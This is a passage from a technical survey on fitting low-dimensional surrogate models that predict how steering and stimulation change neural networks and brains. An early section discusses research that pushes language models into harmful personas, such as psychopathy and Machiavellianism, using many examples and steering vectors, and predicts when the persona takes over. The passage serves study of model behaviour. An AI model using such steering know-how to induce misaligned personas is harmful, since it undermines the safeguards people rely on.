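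For steering, suppose that the log-odds are a linear function of the state at some layer, $x = w^T y + \text{constant}$. Adding a vector $d$ with strength $m$ then changes $x$ by $m\,w^T d$. This is the same amount for every state $y$, so we can write it as $am$. Together,

$$x = b + \gamma N^r + a m, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

Each new example raises $x$ by a little less than the one before, and steering shifts the whole path up or down by a constant.

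To see what this implies, take $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$, $r = 0.5$ and $a = 1$. These values are only for illustration. The table gives the probability of an answer that matches the persona:

| Number of examples | 0 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 36 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Strength 1 | 5% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| Strength 2 | 12% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

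At strength 1, the steering vector adds 3 percentage points with no examples, 23 points with 16 examples, and 1 point with 64. Someone who tested it only on short prompts would conclude that it hardly works.

The persona becomes more likely than not when $x$ passes zero, which happens at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-(am + b)}{\gamma}\right)^{1/r}.$$

In the example, $N^*$ is 16 without steering, 9 at strength 1 and 4 at strength 2. Bigelow and colleagues call this crossing a phase boundary because behaviour changes slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The curve is still smooth, and the fitted values determine its steepness. The crossing point is also sensitive to errors. If $b$ were $-4.4$ instead of $-4$, the crossing without steering would move from 16 examples to about 19.

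### How well the formula predicts

Bigelow and colleagues tested five personas on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They used between 0 and 128 examples and averaged the probabilities over 100 random prompts for each setting. They fitted the four parameters separately for each model and persona. In each round, they left out up to three neighbouring steering strengths and predicted the results at those strengths.

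The average correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For the crossing points $N^*$, it was 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97 respectively. The formula did as well on Llama-3.1-70B (0.98), which adopted the personas after only a few examples. It also worked on a different kind of task, where examples teach the model to swap the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news (0.96). The fit was worse for traits that the model already tends to show, such as an interest in science (0.87).

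These are strong results for four parameters, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the steering strengths were 0.1 apart, so leaving out three of them usually leaves a gap of only 0.4 to fill, and the fit already included every number of examples at other strengths. A smooth curve through the neighbouring results might do nearly as well. A harder test would be to fit $b$, $\gamma$ and $r$ without steering, fit $a$ without examples, and then predict every combination of steering and examples. This would directly test the claim that their effects are additive.

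The formula also holds only for a limited range of steering strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the log-odds rose steadily with strength between −3 and 3 for the three most harmful personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Under much stronger steering, the answers drifted towards 50% even after many examples, whereas the formula predicts that they approach 0% or 100%. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini.

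### What the fits say about the mechanism

Switching models describe activity inside the network, so they can show that the path of reasoning has structure that a single linear rule does not capture. Calling a regime "answer synthesis" or "misaligned" is an interpretation of the recordings, and showing that the regime produces the behaviour would require interventions.

Bigelow and colleagues' interventions support the causal claim that, within a certain range, steering changes the log-odds by about the same amount however many examples the prompt contains. The results are much weaker evidence that the model holds beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" are the difference between the scores the model gives those two tokens, so any network in which examples and steering both add to that difference would produce the same curves. Bigelow and colleagues interpret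 steering as a change in the model's prior belief because its effect doesn't depend on the input, but the formula would make identical predictions if we counted $am$ as evidence.

The formula also doesn't describe how the effect of a push travels through the network. Steering worked best at one layer of each model, which the researchers found by trial. Predicting $a$ for another layer would need a model of the layers, like Nettasinghe and Joseph's.

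Sudden shifts in persona could also come from basins, regions of activation space that attract nearby states as they pass through the layers. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that activations lie in separate basins and that steering can move a state from one to another. Adjusting the steering strength to cross between basins switched a model from one language to another better than a fixed strength did. If basins caused the shifts in persona, the log-odds should jump when steering crosses a boundary, whereas in Bigelow and colleagues' formula they rise linearly with steering strength. Plotting log-odds against strength would help distinguish the two explanations, because even a linear rise in log-odds looks sudden when plotted as probabilities.

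Some beliefs also take more than one variable to describe. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution's mean and spread. The model's internal states followed a curved path as the mean varied. The researchers took states for a mean of 300 and pushed them in a straight line towards those for a mean of 700. When the predicted mean reached 500, the predictions were spread much too widely. Steering along the curved path kept the spread close to its intended value.

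The two-hypothesis formula couldn't have produced the intended result either. Halfway between "the mean is 300" and "the mean is 700", it gives an even mixture of the two distributions. If each has a standard deviation of 100, the mixture has a mean of 500 but a standard deviation of about 224. A surrogate for this belief needs at least two latent variables, one for the mean and one for the spread.

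When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of the input from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread widened and took about 300 more tokens to return to normal. Steering might have a different effect during that period than before or after it, but the experiments didn't combine steering with such a switch.

All of these surrogates must be fitted to each behaviour, and most to each model as well. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tries to predict whether steering will succeed for concepts that were not in the training data. It compares the hidden states with and without steering over the first few tokens, then uses a set of decision trees to make the prediction. On these concepts it scored about 0.7 on macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy that gives every outcome equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The trees have no update rule,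 so they can't predict how the text will develop, and they need a short run of the steered model to make any prediction.

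## Why recordings without interventions are not enough

Carson and Reisizadeh and Kayal and Dashti all fitted their surrogates to recorded states without changing the activity. Such recordings show how a network's state changes, but only from the states the network visited. An intervention often moves the network to a state outside the recordings, where two surrogates that fit the recordings equally well can make different predictions.

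### Three models of a decision

Neuroscientists disagree about how brain circuits make a decision and hold it in memory, partly because different models can produce the same activity. Three of these models can be reduced to one variable $x$, which is positive for "right" and negative for "left":

- Point attractor, $\dot{x} = -x + s$. Activity decays unless the input $s$ sustains it.
- Line attractor, $\dot{x} = s$. The circuit adds up its input and holds the total.
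- Two wells, $\dot{x} = x - x^3 + s$. Without input, activity settles at 1 or −1, and an unstable point at 0 separates the two.

Suppose someone records activity that rises from 0 toward 1 along the curve $x = 1 - e^{-t}$. The point attractor follows this curve if its input is a constant 1, the line attractor if its input is $e^{-t}$, and the two-well model if its input is $e^{-t} - x + x^3$. If nobody measured the input, all three models fit the recording perfectly.

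Once the activity has settled at 1, we can push it towards "left". The table shows where it ends up:

| Model | No push | Push of −0.6 | Push of −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point attractor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Line attractor | 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Two wells | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The small push distinguishes the line attractor from the others. Only the large push distinguishes the point attractor from the two wells, because it carries the activity past the unstable point.

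A missing input can even make the true model look worse than a false one. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes this problem in a simulated zebrafish brain, whose true update rule is known, and concludes that standard error scores can't identify the true model when the only information is past activity. Sensory input keeps the simulated activity going, so a baseline that predicts unchanged activity has a low error. Without that input, the true model predicts that activity decays to rest.

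This kind of confusion is easier to avoid in an artificial network because the researcher knows the task inputs. But even then, if the activity always stays between 0 and 1, for instance, the recordings don't show what the network would do if its activity were −0.2.

### Twin networks

Recordings can also leave most of a network's weights undetermined. A recurrent network with the update rule $\dot{y} = -y + f(Wy + W_{in}\,s)$ passes through exactly the same states when its weights change from $W$ to $W + \Delta$, if $\Delta y = 0$ for every state $y$ that the original network visits. The two networks therefore produce identical recordings.

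In a 200-unit network whose activity stays within eight dimensions, each unit's 200 incoming weights can change in 192 independent directions without altering the recordings. Across the whole network, that is 38,400 directions out of 40,000. Real activity usually spreads a little into the other dimensions, but this spread has so little effect on the quality of a fit that the weights remain only weakly constrained in those directions.

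If we add a vector $d$ to the activity of both networks, the input to their units differs by $\Delta d$. This difference is zero if $d$ lies within the eight dimensions, so the networks respond identically for as long as their activity stays within those dimensions. If $d$ lies outside them, the networks can respond differently from the start.

In *Enhancing the causal predictive power in recurrent network models of neural dynamics* (Zhang, 2025), a 200-unit network learned to make a decision after a delay. Other 200-unit networks, the "twins", then learned to reproduce its behaviour and the activity of each of its units almost perfectly, but their weights differed greatly from the original's. When the original and a twin received the same pattern of stimulation, their activity diverged drastically.

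Latent circuits fitted to the twins' activity did reveal the same low-rank connectivity as in the original network. This is the part of the weights that drives activity during the task. Stimulation aligned with it had very similar effects on all the networks. The conference abstract gives no scores for either result, but both agree with the calculation above.

A full-size copy of a network contains thousands of weights that the recordings barely constrain, and its predictions depend on those weights as soon as an intervention pushes activity outside the dimensions it usually occupies. A low-dimensional surrogate fitted to the same recordings leaves those weights out, so it can be reliable for interventions that keep activity within those dimensions. For other interventions, it typically predicts no effect, which may be just as wrong as the full-size copy's prediction.

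### Activity that the surrogate leaves out

Neuroscientists also can record only a small fraction of a circuit's neurons. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues studied how this affects a fitted model in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024). They simulated two linear networks that both add up an input over time. One is a line attractor, in which a pattern of activity excites itself just enough to persist. The other is a feedforward chain, in which each pattern excites the next and none excites itself. The chain remembers an input only for as long as the signal takes to travel along it.

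Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of each network's neurons and fitted a linear surrogate with five latent variables to each recording. Both surrogates reproduced their recordings very well, and both looked like line attractors. Earlier work measured this with the score $\log_2(\tau_1/\tau_2)$, where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the surrogate's two longest decay times, and took any score above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both surrogates scored above 6, meaning that one pattern of activity decayed more than 64 times more slowly than the next, although the real chain has no such pattern. A surrogate with only five variables can't contain a long chain, so it can produce a long memory only through slow decay.

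A network of two units shows how the mistake arises:

$$\dot{y}_1 = -y_1 + 2y_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad \dot{y}_2 = -y_2 + \text{noise}$$

Suppose we record only unit 1 and fit $\dot{x} = -x + ax + \text{noise}$. Qian and colleagues derive what such a fit converges to as the recording becomes very long. Leaving out a term that penalises large weights, the fitted weights are

$$\hat{A} = (P\,W S P^T)(P S P^T)^{-1},$$

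where $P$ selects the recorded units and $S$ is the covariance matrix of all the units. If both units receive equally strong noise, scaled so that unit 2 has a variance of 1, then unit 1 has a variance of 3 and their covariance is 1. The formula gives $a = 2 \times 1/3 = 2/3$.

The surrogate therefore includes self-excitation that doesn't exist, and its activity decays at a third of the true rate. Unit 1 tends to stay high, but only because unit 2 is usually high at the same time and keeps driving it. Pushing unit 1 up by 1 doesn't change unit 2, so after three time units 5% of the push remains in the network, whereas the surrogate predicts 37%.

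This error depends on one-way connections. Qian and colleagues found that partial recording didn't create false attractors when the connections were symmetric, and that the fit correctly identified line attractors. In nonlinear low-rank networks, partial recording could create additional stable fixed points and oscillations.

A researcher can record every activation of an artificial network, but a low-dimensional surrogate discards most of them. Carson and Reisizadeh's 40 directions capture only about half the variance in the states. The discarded activity can distort the fit, just as unrecorded neurons can. A surrogate calculated from the network's Jacobians, like Nettasinghe and Joseph's, avoids this error because the Jacobian separates the effects of different units.

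Agreement between repeated fits doesn't rule out such errors. In the two-unit example, every long recording gives the same wrong value of $a$. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) reports that, for models of nerve impulses trained on current and voltage, additional current branches made the fits vary less from one another. This consistency didn't establish that the fits had recovered the true dynamics.

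### Predicting the effects of stimulation in brains

Researchers can also fit a surrogate to undisturbed activity and then test it on interventions. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) starts with two simulated circuits that behave almost identically until someone intervenes. Each circuit has two areas of 250 neurons, A and B. A stimulus activates both areas on about half of the trials, called hits, and both stay quiet on the rest. B sends signals back to A in the recurrent circuit but not in the feedforward one.

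Sourmpis and colleagues fitted two kinds of 500-unit network to the activity. The generic kind had sigmoid units and no restrictions on its connections. In the constrained kind, each unit was spiking and either excited or inhibited all its targets, and inhibitory units connected only to their own area. They then stimulated either the excitatory or the inhibitory neurons of area B, without refitting the networks.

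The generic networks predicted the resulting change in the hit rate with an average error of 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 points for the constrained ones. Silencing area B turned every trial into a hit in the generic networks, but it changed the hit rate by 0 points in the original feedforward circuit and by −3 points in the original recurrent one.

The next table compares activity in area A between the fitted networks and the original circuits. Lower numbers are better, and each cell gives the feedforward circuit first and the recurrent one second:

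| Fitted network | Undisturbed | Area B stimulated |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.16, 0.17 | 1.15, 1.22 |
| Constrained | 0.19, 0.18 | 0.25, 0.28 |
| Constrained, but units may both excite and inhibit | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.86, 2.21 |
| Constrained, but inhibition may cross areas | 0.20, 0.18 | 0.54, 1.19 |
| Constrained, but without spikes | 0.17, 0.18 | 0.19, 0.46 |

The generic networks fitted the undisturbed activity best and did far worse under stimulation. The confidence intervals under stimulation are wide, up to ±1.60, so small differences in the last column mean little. Predicting no effect would have been exactly right for the feedforward circuit's hit rate, so an error of 7 points is less impressive than it looks. The size of the generic networks' errors is more informative.

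The restrictions on excitation and inhibition helped because they matched the intervention, which silenced an area by stimulating its inhibitory neurons. In the constrained network, these neurons could only inhibit their targets, and only within their own area. In the generic network, the corresponding units could excite other units or act directly on area A, and the undisturbed activity did not rule this out.

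The difference was smaller in real brains. Sourmpis and colleagues fitted 1,500-unit networks to recordings from six brain areas in mice that had learned to lick after feeling a touch on a whisker, and used them to predict how silencing each area at different times would change how often the mice licked. The generic networks were off by an average of 21 points and the constrained ones by 16, although the generic networks again fitted the undisturbed activity better. Only behaviour was recorded during the silencing, so the predicted changes in activity couldn't be checked.

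### When undisturbed activity is enough

Recordings are more informative when the activity varies a lot. If every unit is recorded and noise pushes a linear network in all directions, the weights estimated with Qian and colleagues' formula converge to the true weights as the recording gets longer. The noise then has much the same effect as an intervention, because it takes the network to many different states.

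Knowing a network's weights also helps. According to *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, recordings from a few neurons are enough to infer the activity of the others well above chance if the connections between them are known. The number of recorded neurons needed depends on the dimensionality of the dynamics, not on the size of the network. The inference fails if the connections are unknown. Developers normally have access to an artificial network's weights. Langdon and Engel used such weights to check a latent circuit they had fitted without interventions, and the circuit then correctly predicted the direction of the effects of two weight changes.

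*BrainDyn* (Viswanath, Ketonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a model can learn from undisturbed activity alone. BrainDyn is a neural network that predicts activity across connected neurons or brain regions. Viswanath and colleagues simulated 1,000 networks of 100 neurons, trained BrainDyn only on undisturbed activity, and tested it on networks in which they had silenced one neuron for 240 to 400 milliseconds.

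BrainDyn's mean squared error over the next 80 milliseconds was 0.665, compared with 0.720 for the best competing model. For predictions starting about a third of a second ahead, the errors were 1.020 and 1.051. Each neuron's activity was scaled to a variance of 1 in the training data, so always predicting the neuron's average would give an error of roughly 1. BrainDyn therefore had some success at short range but little at long range.

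This test is also easier than predicting an intervention's effect in advance. BrainDyn received 320 milliseconds of activity as input, and roughly the last 30 milliseconds came after the silencing began, so the input included the start of the network's response. Silencing one neuron out of 100 may also leave most of the activity almost unchanged, in which case a good forecast of ordinary activity would score well. Scoring the difference between runs with and without the silencing would show how much of the effect BrainDyn predicted.

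### Fitting a surrogate to interventions

If undisturbed recordings leave the update rule open, the obvious remedy is to include interventions in the data. Nejatbakhsh and Wang (2025), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Interventional State Space Models*, argue that the model must also represent what an intervention does. A state-space model describes recorded activity as a noisy function of latent variables that follow an update rule. Theirs adds a mask to the update rule:

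$$x_{t+1} = m_t \odot g(x_t) + B u_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $g$ is the ordinary update rule, $u_t$ is the intervention, $B$ determines which latent variables it reaches, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each entry of $g(x_t)$ by the matching entry of the mask $m_t$, which is 0 for variables the intervention reaches and 1 for all others.

Suppose the ordinary rule would set two latent variables to 0.9 and 0.5, and an intervention applies an input of 3 to the first. The next state is $(3, 0.5)$, apart from noise. Without the mask, it would be $(3.9, 0.5)$. The mask makes this a hard intervention, because the first variable's new value no longer depends on the past.

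To see why this matters, suppose we describe the same system with mixed latent variables, $\hat{x} = Mx$, where $M$ is any invertible matrix. Without a mask, the update rule becomes

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = M g(M^{-1}\hat{x}_t) + M B u_t + M\varepsilon_t,$$

which has the same form as before. Additive interventions therefore can't tell us which mixture is right, however many we collect. The mask rules out most mixtures. In the example, consider the mixed variable $\hat{x}_1 = x_1 + x_2$. After the intervention it equals $3 + 0.5$. It can't count as overwritten, because the 0.5 still depends on the past. It can't count as untouched either, because its usual dependence on $x_1$ has gone.

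Two surrogates that differ only by the mixture $M$ predict the same output under every additive intervention, as long as $B$ and the readout are converted too. This ambiguity is therefore harmless when the surrogate is used to predict the effects of steering. It matters when the goal is to learn what each latent variable does, or to predict what happens when one variable is overwritten on its own.

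### What the theorem guarantees

Nejatbakhsh and Wang proved that interventions can determine the latent variables when the update rule is linear and the embedding is made up of linear pieces. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* extends the result to nonlinear update rules and smooth nonlinear embeddings. In plain words, the assumptions of *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* are:

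- Different latent states produce different activity, and the map between them is smooth in both directions.
- Measurement noise blurs the activity without destroying information about its distribution. Ordinary Gaussian noise satisfies this.
- The noise in the latent variables is Gaussian, has a constant covariance and reaches every direction.
- The update rule is smooth. At one state at least, a small change in any direction still has an effect one step later.
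- With or without interventions, the latent state has some chance of being in any region of the latent space.
- Interventions are hard, and for any two latent variables, at least one intervention overwrites one of them but not the other.

Any two models that satisfy these conditions and fit the data perfectly have the same latent variables, apart from their order, units and zero points. The last condition can be met with few interventions. For example, three are enough for eight variables if each variable is overwritten by a different combination of the three.

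The proof first removes the measurement noise, then shows that any two models that fit can differ only by a linear mixture and a shift, and finally uses the masks to rule out mixtures. The second step doesn't use interventions, because the theorem assumes that noise eventually takes the latent state everywhere. That doesn't happen in a finite recording. A circuit with two wells may never cross from one to the other by itself, so in practice interventions are also needed to move the latent state into regions it might not otherwise reach.

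Most artificial networks run without internal noise, so they don't meet the theorem's conditions. A researcher could add noise to the activations, which is itself an additive intervention. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a surrogate that can represent the true dynamics.

A surrogate can be wrong because several update rules fit the data or because its model class excludes the true rule. Fixing the first problem requires more informative data, but no amount of data can fix the second. In a simulated system with two wells, a nonlinear surrogate fitted without interventions failed to reproduce the transitions between wells. A linear surrogate fitted with interventions also failed, because a linear rule can't have two separate stable points.

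### Results in simulations and recordings

Tests of the nonlinear version used the three decision models, each with two latent variables and ten observed units. Surrogates were fitted to 40 runs of 20 seconds with hard interventions, then tested on 100 new runs with different interventions. Both the linear and nonlinear surrogates recovered the point attractor and the line attractor, but the linear one merged the two wells into one, while the nonlinear one recovered both.

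The surrogates were also tested on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable system that settles into a repeating cycle. The nonlinear surrogate had a rollout accuracy of 0.94 and a latent accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.58 and 0.55 for the linear one. The strongest interventions in these tests were 20% larger than any in the training data, which required slight extrapolation.

The mask depends on which entries of $B$ are exactly zero, but fitting usually leaves small nonzero values everywhere, and each of these would mark a variable as overwritten. Training therefore sets small entries to zero. Without this step, latent accuracy for a simulated neuron fell from 0.97 to 0.74.

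Nejatbakhsh and Wang applied the linear version to recordings from mice whose neurons were stimulated with light and from a macaque whose prefrontal cortex was stimulated electrically. It outperformed an ordinary state-space model on both. They also simulated two kinds of working memory, one based on low-rank connections and the other on a feedforward chain like Qian and colleagues', and the masked model recovered the connections in both.

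The nonlinear version was then fitted to 686 undisturbed and 685 stimulated trials from a macaque, with 96 electrodes and 12 stimulation sites. It outperformed the linear version most clearly in rollouts on stimulated trials, where predictions depend most on the update rule. It had also predicted responses at a new site better in the human recordings. In both comparisons, both versions had been fitted to data that included interventions, so the results are evidence for nonlinear dynamics but don't show how much the interventions helped.

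The human result also suggests that a surrogate can predict well without meeting the theorem's conditions. The researchers estimated from the fitted $B$ that the interventions could separate 93% of the pairs of latent variables for the macaque but only 44% for the human patient. Individual latent variables in the human surrogate may therefore be mixtures, even though its predictions were fairly accurate.

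### Choosing the interventions

In simulations of the two-well system, latent accuracy rose from near chance to almost perfect as the number of interventions in the training data increased from zero to about 600.

The next experiment kept the number of pulses the same and varied their strength and timing. Varying the strength improved latent accuracy by 1.86 standard deviations, and making the timing irregular improved it by 0.71. Pulses of constant strength at regular intervals worked worst. The same trends appeared in the point and line attractors.

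This makes sense given the earlier table of pushes. If every push is −0.6, the surrogate has no training data from beyond the unstable point. If every push is large, it may have little data from near that point, where small differences decide the outcome. Irregular timing also helps because the pushes then arrive when the system is in different states.

The last design choice is how completely an intervention overwrites a variable. The researchers varied this with a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

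$$x_{t+1} = B u_t + (1 - \alpha)\,x^{\text{free}}_{t+1}$$

Here $x^{\text{free}}_{t+1}$ is the value the variable would have reached without the intervention. The intervention is hard at $\alpha = 1$ and purely additive at $\alpha = 0$. Latent accuracy was 0.98 for hard interventions, fell gradually as the interventions became softer, and was poor for purely additive ones.

Some of that decline comes from the surrogate's mask, which assumes that the variable was overwritten and is therefore wrong for additive interventions. Two surrogates without the mask avoided this problem, but neither came close to 0.98 even under its best conditions. This is partly because latent accuracy compares individual variables and so penalises mixtures of them, even those that wouldn't affect the predicted output.

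Steering a language model is an additive intervention, while silencing activity or pasting it in from another run is closer to a hard one. A steering direction $d$ of length one can also be used for a hard intervention by setting the state's component along it to a chosen value $\beta$:

$$y \leftarrow y - (y \cdot d)\,d + \beta d$$

This removes that component's dependence on the past. The intervention is fully hard for a latent variable only if the variable depends on $d$ alone. In the earlier two-unit network, for example, overwriting unit 2 leaves unit 1's contribution to the weighted sum $x = y_1 + 3.33\,y_2$ in place. In a transformer, attention at the next layer can also bring the removed information back from earlier tokens.

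Someone who only wants to predict the effect of steering can fit a surrogate to additive interventions that vary enough in strength, direction and location. Hard interventions are worth adding when someone plans to interpret or overwrite the surrogate's individual variables.

Intervention data are much easier to collect in an artificial network than in a brain. The macaque's 685 stimulated trials came from 14 recording sessions, in which the experimenters stimulated through only 12 of the 96 electrodes. In an artificial network, a researcher can intervene on any activation and repeat the same run with and without the intervention. If the network has no internal randomness, the difference between the two runs is exactly the intervention's effect, so even one pair of runs gives a noise-free example for fitting or testing a surrogate.

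## Where surrogates break down

A surrogate that predicts one intervention well can fail on another that has a different direction, is larger, or occurs while the network is processing a different kind of input. These failures have different causes, and a few extra runs of the network are usually enough to distinguish them.

### Directions the surrogate leaves out

Many surrogates keep only the directions in which activity varies most, but a direction with little variance can still affect what the network does.

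*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026) tested this on a network of 512 units that controls an agent moving along a virtual track. The agent earns a reward by stopping in a particular zone. A cue marks the zone on half of the trials. On the others, the network has to work out the agent's position by adding up its speed, which varies from step to step.

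Hawes and Nolan calculated the principal components of the network's activity. At every time step they set some of the components to zero, converted the result back into the activity of the 512 units, and let the network continue from there. This turns the network into a surrogate. If activity is measured from its average, the modified network follows $x' = Q^T F(Qx)$, where $x$ contains the values of the components they kept, the columns of $Q$ are those components, and $F$ is the network's own update rule.

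With four components, the clamped network could still track its location, but it earned fewer rewards. It needed 15 components to earn more than 99% of the rewards. The sixth component accounts for only 4.1% of the variance, and clamping components beyond the first four hardly affected how well a decoder could read the location. Yet clamping the sixth alone cut performance on uncued trials by 93%. The network's activity stayed in its usual region and the units' firing rates in their usual range, so the clamp hadn't forced the network into unusual states.

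The first two components predicted the effects of some interventions. The agent never stopped when Hawes and Nolan held these components at values typical of a place far from the reward zone, and it stopped everywhere on the track when the values were typical of the zone. The two components are therefore enough to predict roughly where the agent will try to stop, but not whether it will earn the reward.

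The network's weights help explain the difference. Hawes and Nolan split the weight matrix into rank-one pieces and ordered them by strength. The two strongest pieces maintain the location estimate. After a sudden change of speed, this estimate was wrong, and the full network corrected it one step later. With only the two strongest pieces, the error remained, because the correction comes from the combined effect of many weak pieces. The network earned over 75% of the rewards with the strongest five pieces, but needed at least 224 to earn more than 99%. A surrogate might need far fewer than 224 variables, because fitting a new low-rank network can build the correction into a few variables, which removing pieces from the original matrix can't do.

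Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, found that the strongest pieces of a weight matrix are a poor guide to function. They trained 100-unit networks to add up one of two inputs, depending on context. Fewer than ten dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variance in activity. But when they rebuilt an example network's weights from the strongest pieces, they needed 88 to get within four times the original error. Adding a piece could also make the network worse. A version with 60 pieces made the right choices on one type of trial, but adding the 61st sent the activity to the wrong choice. The extra piece changed the dynamics only slightly, near the states where trials begin, but the later dynamics didn't correct the mistake.

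Krause and colleagues instead measured how much each direction affects the next state. Removing a unit-length direction $a$ from the outputs of the weight matrix gives $\hat{W} = W - a\,a^T W$. At a state $y$, this moves the next state by an amount proportional to $|a^T W f(y)|$. The direction with the largest effect at that state is therefore the direction of the recurrent input $W f(y)$. They collected these directions along the paths the network normally follows, weighted each by its effect, and extracted the main directions of the collection, which they call the operative dimensions. Fifteen were enough for the context task, and 29 for a network that produces sine waves.

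The method preserves the dynamics only at the states it samples. When Krause and colleagues sampled random states instead, the same number of directions performed much worse. The effect of an intervention that moves the network away from its usual paths may therefore depend on directions that the method discarded.

One can check for this problem by clamping the network to the surrogate's directions, as Hawes and Nolan did, and seeing whether it still behaves normally. Another check is to add latent variables and refit the surrogate. If the predicted effects of interventions change while the fit to ordinary activity barely improves, the smaller surrogate was missing something important for predicting interventions.

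### Pushes that the encoder misreads

A surrogate can have the right number of variables and still mispredict how much a push changes them. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, 2025) studies networks where this problem is easy to see. The simplest has rank-one weights, $W = \frac{1}{N}\,m\,n^T$, like the one-variable networks LINT fits, but it applies the activation function after the weights. The latent variable $x = \frac{1}{N}\,n^T y$ then satisfies closure exactly. Adding a vector $d$ to the activity $y$ changes $x$ by $n^T d / N$. If $d$ is perpendicular to $n$, the push decays without changing $x$.

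A unit's entry in $m$ determines how its activity follows the latent variable, and its entry in $n$ determines how much it influences that variable. A unit with a zero entry in $n$ can therefore reflect the network's memory perfectly without affecting it. Dinc and colleagues call such units redundant.

One demonstration used a network that stores two bits, with 100 redundant units added and random connections among all the units, about twice as strong as the connections that do the task. Stimulating the original units switched the stored memory, but after stimulation of the redundant units the network quickly returned to its previous state, even though the two groups were densely connected.

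An encoder fitted to undisturbed recordings can easily confuse activity that feeds back into the network with activity that doesn't. Suppose two units always have the same activity, but only the first feeds back. An encoder could read the first unit, the second, or their average, and all three would fit the recordings equally well. Adding 1 to the second unit would then change the three encoders' outputs by 0, 1 and 0.5 respectively. The correct change is 0, because the second unit doesn't feed back into the network.

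It isn't clear how common redundant units are in practice. Dinc and colleagues found few, if any, in the networks they trained, so they had to add them by hand. But a milder version of the problem does occur in Hawes and Nolan's network. Changing the activity of less than 2% of the units shifted where the agent stopped, provided Hawes and Nolan chose those units by their measured effect on behaviour. When they chose units by their contribution to the principal components, they needed larger groups.

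Repeating the intervention at smaller sizes helps identify this kind of error, because a smooth network responds almost linearly to a small enough intervention. If the surrogate's prediction is still off by the same percentage at a tenth of the original size, either its encoder encodes the intervention incorrectly or the surrogate lacks a direction that transmits the intervention's effect. If the percentage error shrinks towards zero, the original intervention was too large for the surrogate to predict the response accurately.

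### Pushes that are too large

A single tanh unit shows how quickly a linear surrogate can lose accuracy. The function has a slope of 1 at zero, so a surrogate computed there predicts an activation equal to the input:

| Input | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's prediction | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unit's activation | 0.0997 | 0.762 | 0.964 |
| Overprediction | 0.3% | 31% | 107% |

These errors come from a single step. If the unit also feeds back into itself, they build up. Suppose it follows $y' = \tanh(1.5\,y)$. The linear surrogate at zero is $x' = 1.5\,x$, and both start at 0.1:

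| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 1.14 | 2.56 | 5.77 |
| Network | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The prediction is 2% too high after two steps and nearly seven times too high after ten. As in the error bound for steering language models, each step adds a new error and passes on the old ones. With a feedback weight of 0.5 instead of 1.5, both the activity and the error would shrink toward zero.

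This unit also has two stable states, at about 0.86 and −0.86. A linear surrogate computed around 0.86 has a slope of 0.39, so it predicts that the unit will recover from any push. This prediction is correct for a push of −0.8, which leaves the unit at 0.06. But a push of −0.9 takes the unit just below zero, and it then moves to −0.86. Increasing the size of the push by 0.1 therefore raises the surrogate's final error from 0 to 1.72.

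A single linear rule can't predict a switch between two separate stable states, however much data it is fitted to. Suppose a linear rule $x' = Ax + b$ had two fixed points, $p$ and $q$. Subtracting one fixed-point equation from the other gives $A(p - q) = p - q$, so every point on the line through $p$ and $q$ is also fixed. A state pushed partway from $p$ to $q$ would stay where it landed instead of settling at either point. A surrogate that predicts a switch therefore needs a nonlinear update rule, or several linear rules with a way to change between them.

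In language models, the size of perturbation at which a linear prediction fails depends on the prompt. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied when models still answer correctly after a prompt is damaged by deleting, replacing or misspelling words, or by inserting irrelevant sentences. They subtracted the last token's state on the clean prompt from its state on the damaged prompt, and added a fraction of this difference to the clean state. They then compared the resulting change in a token's score with the change predicted by the gradient at the clean state.

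The prediction was close at a quarter of the difference, whether or not the model had answered the damaged prompt correctly. At the full difference, errors near the last layer were about six to eight times larger for prompts the model got wrong than for prompts it got right. The gradient uses every dimension of the state, so this failure comes from nonlinearity, not missing directions. These displacements came from damaged text, so a steering vector of the same size could give different results.

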